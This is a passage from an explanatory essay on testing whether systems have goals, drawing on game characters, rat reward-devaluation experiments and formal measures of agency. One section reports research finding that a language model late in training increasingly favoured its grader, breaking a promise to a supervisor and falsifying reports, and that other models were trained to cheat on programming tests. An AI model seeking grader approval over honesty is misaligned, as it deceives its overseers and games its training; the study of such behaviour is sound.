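The entrance example shows the difference. A programmer could give "go to the lit door" a score of 1 and "go to the dark door" a score of 0, and have the guard take the action with the higher score. This guard would behave exactly like Program A, and its program would contain no information about where either door leads. Suppose the programmer instead gives the state "guard is with the player" a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. These values don't tell the guard which door to take until the program also predicts where each door leads. With the prediction added, the result is Program B. In symbols, the program chooses the action *a* with the highest

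*V*(*T*(*s*, *a*)),

where *s* is the present state, *T* predicts the state after the action and *V* gives that state's value. *T* is the outcome model. State values are useless for choosing an action without some such model, but a program can compare action scores without one. Researchers have since proved a related result, that agents which care only about the immediate outcome need not contain a model of their world.

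A program that has *T* and *V* can calculate a score for every action, but nobody can recover *T* and *V* from the scores. If we only know that television scores 20, we can't tell whether it is supposed to relieve boredom or loneliness.

An object's advertisement is something between an action score and a full outcome model. In Doornbos's version, the program adds the advertised amount to the Sim's current need level and calculates how happy the Sim would be at the new level. The advertisement serves as *T* and the response curves as *V*, so the Sim selects actions by their predicted outcomes, looking one action ahead. Its goals are also separate from its actions, because one object can serve several needs and several objects can serve the same need.

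The response curves serve much of the purpose of a stored goal, although they rank all levels instead of naming one to reach. If a designer turned the fun curve upside down, so that Sims were happier when bored, the television and every other object that advertised only fun would get a negative score, without anyone editing the objects. If scores were attached directly to actions, the designer would have to change them one by one.

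An advertisement is a very limited outcome model, though, because it covers only the Sim's needs. A *F.E.A.R.* soldier's planner can work out that the soldier should reload in order to shoot, because the recorded effect of reloading is the precondition of shooting. Advertisements don't record that buying food fills the fridge, or that repairing the stove makes cooking possible, so a planner could not build such sequences from them.

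Designers can also adjust an advertisement simply to make Sims use an object more or less often, which makes it less of a prediction and more of an action score. *Competent Handling of Fires*, a player-made modification for *The Sims 3*, quotes lines from the game's data that list separate "advertised" and "actual" values for each change to a Sim. When an alien Sim makes a certain kind of repair, the advertised change to its brain power is 0 and the actual change is −25. If the program scores the repair by the advertised value, the alien will not take this loss into account when choosing, however many repairs it makes.

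### An object that does not deliver

An object could also advertise a benefit that it never provides. Suppose the house has two fridges, both close to the Sim. An empty one advertises 40 for food, and a full one advertises 30 and provides it. At a food level of 30, the empty fridge scores 40 and the full one scores 33, so a Sim that always takes the highest score goes to the empty fridge. The Sim acts out eating, but its food level does not rise.

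When the program chooses again, the empty fridge still advertises 40. If the Sim's food level has meanwhile fallen to 28, the empty fridge scores 41.6 and the full one 34.2. Eating a meal would have lowered both scores, but the failed attempt leaves the Sim hungrier, which raises the empty fridge's score. The empty fridge keeps the higher score at every food level down to 0. Another need, such as sleep, may interrupt the Sim for a while, but it will then return to the empty fridge and may starve even though a full one is nearby.

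Choosing at random among the top-scoring actions would probably save the Sim. If it chose between the two fridges in proportion to their scores, it would pick the empty one about 55% of the time, with about a 1 in 20 chance of picking it five times in a row. Although Maxis added randomness partly because the Sims were too good at looking after themselves, in this house randomness would help the Sim look after itself.

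Doornbos had noticed a related problem in 1997. He wrote that the program might need to record failed interactions, because otherwise their scores would stay the same and a Sim would probably keep choosing them. But such a record might not help with the empty fridge, since the procedure for eating finishes normally. The program would have to compare the change in the Sim's food level after the meal with the advertised gain.

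Forbus and Wright suggest this as an exercise for readers, called "Skeptical Sims". They confirm that ordinary Sims cannot tell whether an experience was worth it. A sceptical Sim would compare its levels before and after using an object and scale the object's future advertisements accordingly. If one worthless meal halved the empty fridge's advertisement to 20, that fridge would score 24.8 at a food level of 28, and the Sim would go to the full fridge. Sims could then learn, in a simple way, what actions do, which is the one feature that *F.E.A.R.*'s soldiers lack.

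Forbus and Wright do not say what caused the collapses at the Joy Booth, but a false advertisement may have contributed. Under Doornbos's formula, a booth that filled a Sim's needs for social contact, fun and mood would score zero once all three were above their cut-offs, whereas a booth that advertised far more than it delivered would keep its high score. Forbus and Wright set the booth's advertisements in one window and its effects in a separate procedure, so the advertisements could easily have differed from the effects.

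The Sim at the empty fridge may still have the goal of being fed. Its program picks the fridge because of a predicted rise in the Sim's food level, and the prediction is false. People also go to restaurants that turn out to be closed, but unlike the Sim, they don't usually go back five minutes later. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a starving Sim would never open a fridge that delivered 40 but advertised nothing. In an ordinary house, where the fridge delivers what it advertises, an observer can't tell whether the Sim's choices depend on the food or on the advertisement, as with the guard's lamp and the open door.

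## Tests that change an outcome or what an action does

Emptying a Sim's fridge soon shows whether the Sim is responding to the food or to the fridge's advertisement. Psychologists who study animals depend on interventions like this because they can't read a rat's program.

Coping with a disturbance is not by itself a sign of a goal, though. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), who want researchers to test AI agents much as they test animals, describe a comparison of two ways to make simulated robots walk. One used controllers that had learned from experience, and the other used simple oscillators that took no input from sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the sensor readings became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillators kept working, even though an oscillator repeats the same movements wherever they lead. Changing how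 desirable a result is, or whether the action still produces it, is a more revealing test.

### Belief and desire in rats

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they had proposed five years earlier. Under this standard, we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both. A rat's lever pressing meets the belief criterion if it depends on what the rat has learned about the result of pressing, and the desire criterion if it depends on how much the rat now wants that result.

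Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested for desire. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and received another kind whatever they did. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, a thesis that reviews this research, the rats earned 100 rewards, the first 50 for one press each and the other 50 for an average of nine presses each. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food from the lever, and the other half an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got anything for it, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

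Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Withholding the food in the final test was equally important. If the lever had still delivered it, the rats might have stopped because each press brought something disgusting, which they could have learned without knowing beforehand what a press would bring. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a later experiment in which rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, and pressed less only when the pellets returned.

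Long training can produce this insensitivity. In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, which Nelson describes, rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards before half of each group acquired an aversion to the food. In the unrewarded test, the aversion significantly reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 rewards but made little difference in those that had earned 500, although they too pressed less once the food was back. Psychologists call the overtrained rat's pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of the result.

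Factors other than the amount of training also affect whether rats stay sensitive to a reward's value. Rats whose food depends on how many times they press tend to stay sensitive to its value for longer than rats whose food depends on the time elapsed. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found no loss of sensitivity after extended training when rats had several actions and several rewards. The loss is harder to produce in people, and *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to create inflexible habits by overtraining.

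An overtrained rat resembles a guard whose program looks up each move in a list, but the rat may still have what it needs to adjust its pressing to the value of the food. When Coutureau and Killcross inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats' pressing once again depended on that value. So the rats had not lost the connection between pressing and food, though the behavioural test alone would have suggested that they had.

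A rat can also fail the test because it hasn't yet discovered that it no longer wants the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half were given an injection straight after the sucrose that made them ill, and half were given it six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water. Rescorla has found effects without a second taste, so the second taste may be necessary only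 for actions some distance from the reward.

### Food that comes only to those who stay away

An experimenter can test for belief by reversing what the action does. On an omission schedule, the animal gets food only if it doesn't respond. Dickinson and three colleagues used a version of this in a 1998 experiment, which Nelson also describes. Rats first learned to press two levers for pellets, earning either 120 or 360 rewards on each. Then a sucrose solution began to arrive at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The rats with less training cut down on pressing the lever that delayed the sucrose, while those with more training kept pressing it.

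In Wayne Hershberger's experiment, a food bowl moved away from a chick that approached it and towards a chick that retreated, so the chick had to walk away from the food to get it. The chicks kept approaching the bowl. On Heyes and Dickinson's standard, this counts against the explanation that chicks approach food because they believe approaching will get it.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff disagreed, arguing that the chicks still got the food about 30% of the time, which might be often enough to sustain the belief that approaching works. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson presented data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the pigeon gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked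 because it believed that pecking produced food, the food that came without pecking should not have revived the pecking. This is good evidence about the pigeon, but it doesn't establish that the chicks went through the same cycle.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that no experiment can test one belief in isolation, since changing some background assumption can always explain the result away. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example of how their own test could mislead. Making a hungry rat thirsty changes how much it works for sucrose solution only if it has previously consumed the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rat's action had nothing to do with desire. But Heyes and Dickinson think researchers must sometimes be willing to give up an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or they will end up applying it to sunflowers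 that turn to the light.

The remaining objection was that the standard neglects animals' evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson reply that evolution can fit a reaction to an animal's usual surroundings so well that the reaction looks rational. They want to know whether the individual animal's own psychological processes are rational, which can only be tested by putting the animal in a situation where the usual connections no longer hold. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, is less willing to fix a criterion in advance. Chemists studied samples of gold before they could define it, and Allen thinks scientists should likewise compare animals, people and machines before deciding what it takes to have states that are about something.

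### A causal definition of an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as any system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

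Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

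If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Changing *p* or *q* can reverse the better choice:

| *p* (moves as intended) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the first row, a mouse that always goes right and a mouse that chooses right in order to get the cheese both get it as often as possible. Only the second mouse switches to the left in the middle two rows.

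Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a graph:

1. Draw the ordinary variables and their effects. The mouse's decision *D* affects its position *X*, which affects whether it gets the cheese, *U*. This gives *D* → *X* → *U*.
2. Give each variable a "mechanism", which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy, that of *X* is the slipperiness *p*, and that of *U* is the cheese's location *q*.
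3. Hold everything else fixed while changing one mechanism, and draw an arrow to any mechanism that changes in response. For this mouse, there are arrows from *p* and from *q* to the policy.
4. Cut a variable off from its effects to separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to *p*, so position was only a means. Nothing comes after *U*, so there is no such cut to make there, and the arrow from *q* remains.
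5. Check that the policy responds because of what the decision does. If *D* no longer affects *X*, the mouse has no reason to adapt to *q*, and the response should disappear.

The procedure then labels *D* a decision and *U* the goal of that decision, without anyone having to specify in advance which part is the agent or what its goal is. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions, two of which are demanding. The system must respond to every change with the best available policy, and the experimenter must be able to make each change in a way the system can take into account. The mouse, for example, could learn about new ice over many trials. A rat with a strong habit would violate the first assumption, so the procedure might miss a goal the rat still has.

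### Testing the guards

It is less obvious how a guard in a game could find out about a change. Suppose the guard in the entrance example has two actions, taking the left path and taking the right. Program A takes the path on the side of the lit door, a third program takes the path on the side of the open door, and Program B predicts where each path leads.

The first test changes the desired result by putting an alarm switch outside whichever entrance is closed and replacing "player" with "alarm switch" in Program B's stored result. The other programs have no stored result to replace. The second test changes what the actions do. It restores the original goal and crosses the paths, so that the left path ends at the right entrance and the right path at the left one. The table gives the share of rounds in which the guard achieves the desired result.

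| Change | Program A | Open-door rule | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alarm switch instead of player | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Paths crossed, programs left alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Paths crossed, record of where they lead corrected | 0% (no record) | 0% (no record) | 100% |

Program B doesn't learn, so practice on the crossed paths wouldn't help it. A tester who couldn't look inside the program would see all three guards keep failing and might conclude that none of them was an agent.

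Correcting Program B's record is different from rewriting the program, because the correction changes only the information about where the paths lead. The program still works out which path to take, whether the guard is looking for the player or for the alarm switch. A programmer could also fix Program A by instructing it to take the path on the dark side, but that edit makes the decision for the program, and it would send the guard to the wrong entrance if the guard's job were to reach the switch.

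### Testing the game characters

A ghost in *Pac-Man* turns towards a new target as soon as the program supplies one, so it passes a test that changes the desired result. It only appears to pass a devaluation test. Whenever Pac-Man eats an energizer, touching him becomes bad for the ghosts and they stop chasing him, but they stop because a programmer made energizers trigger frightened mode. If touching Pac-Man became harmful without an energizer, the ghosts would keep chasing him. Heyes and Dickinson warn about this situation, in which a reaction looks rational only because it suits the usual circumstances.

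Suppose a programmer reverses the movement code, so that a ghost that chooses right goes left. The ghost will walk away from its target, and nothing in the program will detect the mistake. If the programmer also corrects the record of which tile each exit leads to, the ghost will choose correctly again. The rewritten ghost that turns in the direction where its target lies farthest makes the same choices in the normal game, but it has no such record, so it can't be fixed this way.

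*Halo 2*'s behaviour tree fails both tests. It has no stored result to change, and if grenades healed enemies, a developer would have to adapt it by editing a check or moving an entry, which would be like giving Program A a new rule. The code that picks a place to shoot from does better. It looks for a good range for the character's weapon, so a weapon with a shorter range should make it pick a closer spot.

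A soldier in *F.E.A.R.* responds to a changed goal in its very next plan, without having to experience the result first, so in this respect it is more flexible than some of the rats. It can also discover for itself that a particular door is blocked, but not that reloading no longer loads a gun. The soldier with the empty gun planned to reload and shoot. If reloading stopped working and nobody changed its recorded effect, the gun would still be empty and the planner would produce the same plan again. If a programmer deleted "gun loaded" from the effects of reloading, the planner would immediately switch to approaching and attacking by hand.

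Jacopin's table of finished plans would meet only one of the two criteria, because it would respond to a new goal that it covered but not to a correction to the record of what actions do. Like an overtrained rat, a table indexed only by situation would respond to neither change.

The Sims meet the desire criterion in a limited way. A Sim that has just eaten loses interest in the fridge and may watch television instead, without first returning to the fridge to learn that food is now less appealing. Experimenters similarly feed a rat before a test, but they also use a second food to check that the rat has lost interest in one food in particular. A Sim has only one hunger level, so a meal makes every food less attractive to it.

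Ordinary Sims fail the belief test, as the empty fridge example showed. Forbus and Wright's sceptical Sims would pass it, and they are the only ones of these characters that would learn from experience that a familiar action had stopped working.

### Whether the designer is part of the system

Under the causal definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy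 usually wouldn't adapt.

Counting the author as part of the system could make every script an agent. If the paths to the entrances crossed, the author of Program A would write a new rule. If vehicles became deadly to ride in, Bungie would move an entry in the *Halo 2* tree. The test was meant to distinguish Program A from Program B, and with the author included it no longer does.

Testing a character together with its designer can also change which goal the test detects. A ghost in chase mode steers towards a tile, but Iwatani wanted players to enjoy the game. If players had loved constant pursuit, the combined system of ghost and designer would presumably have dropped scatter mode. In *The Sims* the two goals conflicted, since Maxis added randomness that made the Sims worse at satisfying their own needs. A test of the Sims and Maxis together would detect the goal of improving the player's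 experience, and might miss the Sims' goal of satisfying their own needs.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that the creation process matters, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is a reasonable explanation of why a thermostat suits its house. Allen describes Ruth Millikan's more extreme view that a state is about something only because similar states helped the system's ancestors to survive. On her view, an exact copy of a person that formed by accident would have no beliefs at all. Allen points out that this history makes no difference for some purposes. For example, he is just as likely to end his sentence with a full stop whether he had a normal past or came together by accident two seconds ago.

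The answer therefore depends on what one wants to explain. Bungie's developers are part of the explanation for why *Halo 2*'s marines have sensible priorities, but not for what the marines' program can do when circumstances change during play. Heyes and Dickinson made the same distinction when they set evolution aside and considered only the individual animal. Their approach is more useful for working out what must be inside a system that has a goal, though it excludes some systems whose apparent purposes come from a designer.

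### Opposed beliefs in a language model

Researchers can try to change what a language model believes, though they cannot edit a slot in it marked "goal". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this to find out whether models seek high scores from their grader, the automatic process that scores their outputs during reinforcement learning. A model whose goal is a high score and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The grader and the developers then correspond to the lamp and the open door.

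The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated the grader's preferences as established fact. If the preferences had been stated in the prompt, a model might have disbelieved them or recognised the statement as a test. One copy of the model learned, for instance, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents never depicted a model acting on these preferences, because the copies might have imitated it. Like the correction to Program B's record, the documents were meant to supply facts and leave the decision to the system.

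Two conflicting preferences are necessary because a model may infer one from another. In early trials with a single preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. With opposed preferences, the model has to take sides. If *R* is the share of outputs with feature *f*, the researchers calculate

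Δ = logit *R*(grader wants *f*, other party doesn't) − logit *R*(other party wants *f*, grader doesn't),

where logit *x* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). A positive Δ means that the model leans towards the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure useful when a feature is already very common or very rare.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party, either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but these results only partly validate the method.

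They then applied it to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's actions favored the grader over each of the other parties more at later stages, but changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to finish its task.

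| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the preferences were reversed | Difference | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late model usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. A test involving falsified reports gave similar results. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

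These results are evidence that the late o3 model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. The model was trained further on the documents, but nobody rewarded it for keeping or breaking promises during that training. Still, the evidence for an increase comes from one training run, and the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Finding no effect would also be hard to interpret, because models sometimes don't recall the documents during a task, much as a rat may not yet know that it no longer likes sucrose.

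The experiments change the model's beliefs about how to win the grader's approval, but not how much that approval is worth. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, their measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid being modified. The cut that Kenton and colleagues use to separate ends from means suggests a further experiment, in which researchers teach the model that the grader's scores no longer have consequences. A model that wanted approval only as a means should then stop favouring the grader, while one that wanted it for its own sake should continue.

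## Tests that predict behaviour from a supposed goal

An experimenter who devalues a reward or crosses two paths has to guess which change will be revealing. Dennett's intentional stance suggests another test, in which the experimenter supposes the system has a certain goal, works out how something with that goal would behave, and measures how well this predicts what the system does.

### Agent or device

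Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device description goes straight from inputs to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

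where *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same for the device descriptions.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its direction based on its last move and the kind of square ahead. There are 24 possible situations with four directions to choose from in each, so about 280 trillion devices are possible even without random errors. An agent has one of only four goals, one for each balloon, and can have any error rate. In the results below, a lower number means the description predicted the path better.

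| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of about 940 to 1. The roundabout path still counts as an agent's because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. Another path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. With a single goal, the agent description did worse than the device description (92.1 against 64.5), but it did far better (30.3) when Orseau and colleagues let the goal change partway. A *F.E.A.R.* soldier whose program switches between two goals at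 a blocked door could look like a device to an observer who assumed it had only one.

The test can also favour a goal-based description of a system that doesn't look ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays go at a high level even without searching through future moves. A device description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

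The guard in the entrance example is closer to the thermostat. Suppose that in ten rounds each entrance is open five times, and the guard always goes to the entrance that is both lit and open. The agent description says that the guard wants to reach the player and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. Averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, it gives ten correct choices a probability of 1/11. For the device description, suppose the observer allows a separate habit for each position of the lamp, as the gridworld devices do for each situation. Each habit gives its five choices a probability of 1/6, and together they give 1/36. The probability that the guard is an agent is then

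(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47 ≈ 0.77,

and after 100 rounds it is 0.96. Program A gets these figures as well as Program B, though Program A is only a rule about a lamp. But if the observer's device description is "go to the lit door", with a single unknown error rate, it also gives the ten choices a probability of 1/11. The answer then stays at 0.5 however long the observer watches. The result depends on which devices the observer thought of, and Orseau and colleagues accept this, describing the probability as subjective.

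Other researchers have formalised the intentional stance without comparing predictions in this way. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) attributes to a system states that combine belief-like and desire-like features.

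### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a supposed goal with chance rather than with a list of devices. It defines a decision as goal-directed towards a result to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises for that result.

A clumsy agent can have a goal too, so the hypothesis has to cover every level of skill. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. This avoids crediting the agent with any habits beyond those its success requires. For a single decision, these least-committed policies choose option *d* with probability

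*q*(*d*) = e^(*βu*(*d*)) / Σ e^(*βu*(*d*′)),

where *u*(*d*) is the expected value of the option, the sum runs over all the options *d*′, and *β* is a "rationality parameter". If *β* is 0, every option is equally likely. As *β* grows, the policy settles on the best option, and if *β* is negative, it prefers the worst.

The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a system choosing among *n* options is

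MEG = max E[log₂ *q*(*d*) − log₂(1/*n*)].

The average E is over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over the family of policies *q*. If the system makes several decisions, their scores add up. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A score of 1 bit for a decision means that the best prediction typically gives the actual choice twice the probability that chance would.

The guard has two options. Let reaching the player be worth 1 and missing the player 0. The family then contains one policy for every probability *q* of choosing the open entrance. If the guard really chooses it with probability *p*, the prediction scores

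*p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*) + 1.

For a guard that is right 80% of the time, different predictions give different scores:

| Predicted success rate | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 99% | −0.34 |

The best prediction is always the guard's real success rate, so this guard's MEG is 0.28 bits. A guard that always picks the open entrance scores log₂ 1 + 1 = 1 bit, and one that picks at random scores 0. The table also shows why the family has to include imperfect policies. A policy that never errs gives a mistake a probability of zero, so if the family contained only this policy, a single mistake would push the score to minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues get the same result for a mouse that moves towards some cheese 80% of the time, though they use natural logarithms, so their value is 0.19 instead of 0.28.

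### Making the lamp random

While the lamp is accurate, Programs A and B both score 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes a system only under the conditions in which it is measured. They suggest that measuring again after an intervention might separate true goals from spurious ones. They leave this to future work, but it is easy to try on the guards.

If the lamp lights a door at random, Program A still goes to the lit door, but that door is now open only half the time. Its score is ½ log₂ *q* + ½ log₂(1 − *q*) + 1, which peaks at 0 when *q* = ½. Program B does not use the lamp, so it still scores a full bit. The open-door rule can also be written as a two-entry table keyed to door sensors.

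| Guard | Accurate lamp | Random lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Program B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Table keyed to door sensors | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The table matches Program B in both conditions, so the random lamp, like the broken one, only shows which guards depend on the lamp.

A score of 0 can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose Program B has a false record in which the lit door always leads to the player. It still stores its goal and chooses by predicted outcome, but now it follows the lamp, so its score falls to 0, the same as Program A's. An observer who had only seen the accurate lamp could not have predicted this, even knowing the guard's goal.

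Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that choose the best action according to some internal model of the world. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system has correctly learned that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Then its patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit all the observations so far. In one, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who knows that the system's goal is for patients to recover therefore still can't tell which treatment it will pick.

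Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice in the new circumstances, using only what the agent did and what followed in the old ones. The condition is easier to meet if the value that the intervention imposes was already common. The observer would have learned much more about the guards if the lamp had sometimes lit the wrong door.

### A guard that is always wrong

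A guard that picks the closed entrance every time also scores 1 bit, because the family includes policies with a negative *β*, and one of them predicts this guard perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the single worst policy scores as highly as the single best one, and explain that they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. Ten wrong choices in a row are as unlikely by chance as ten right ones. They mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance, but they don't do this, for simplicity.

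Neither version works well for the crossed paths, where all three guards always go to the wrong entrance. The unsigned measure gives each guard the full bit, including the two with no stored goal. The signed measure gives each guard −1, as though they were avoiding the player, but Program B still has the stored goal of reaching the player, and only its record of the paths is wrong.

### When nobody knows the goal

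An observer often has no particular goal in mind. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every goal in some class and take the highest. The class can be all the ways of valuing a chosen set of variables. If the only variable is whether the guard reaches the player, the guard effectively prefers reaching the player, prefers not to, or is indifferent.

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the observer of the random lamp also considers the goal "be at the lit door", Program A scores its full bit again. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of goals is rich enough, so they advise leaving the actions out. Being at the lit door is technically a result and not an action, but it does little more than describe what Program A does. An observer can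 also leave out too much. Pinky would probably score lower against Pac-Man's own tile than against the tile four ahead of him, which few players would think of. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal and doesn't show that there is none.

They prove several other properties of the measure:

- *Scale does not matter.* Doubling the value of every result, or adding 5 to it, leaves the score unchanged.
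- *The score has limits.* It is never below 0, and it can't exceed the sum of log₂ *n* over all the decisions. A *Pac-Man* ghost with three exits can score at most 1.58 bits at one junction, and a guard can score at most 10 bits in ten rounds.
- *There is no score without influence.* If nothing the system does can affect a result, its score for that result is 0.
- *Means score at least as highly as ends.* If the system's decisions affect a distant result only through a nearer one, and the nearer one screens off everything else the decisions depend on, the system scores at least as highly for the nearer result.

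Because of the last property, an observer can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But it also limits what the observer can learn from the score. If catching the player sets off a siren, and nothing else does, a guard that scores 1 bit for the siren also scores 1 bit for catching the player. Kenton and colleagues could distinguish the two goals by disconnecting the siren and seeing whether the guard adapts.

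### A walk beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with cliff squares in between. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

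Their program finds the best prediction by adjusting *β* until the model policy does as well on average as the real one. When the goal is unknown, the program also adjusts a small neural network that assigns a value to each square. This search can get stuck before it finds the best network, so the result is only guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true score.

One experiment mixed random moves into a good policy. With 10% of moves random, the score was 2.4 for the known goal and 26.1 for the best goal the search found. With 50% random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90% random, both were close to 0. The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by widening the goal.

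| Width of goal | Score for the known goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. MacDermott and colleagues say that the known-goal score falls as the task gets easier, though it rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal predicts its path better than its real goal does. An observer using this measure would pick the wrong goal here, even though the right one was available.

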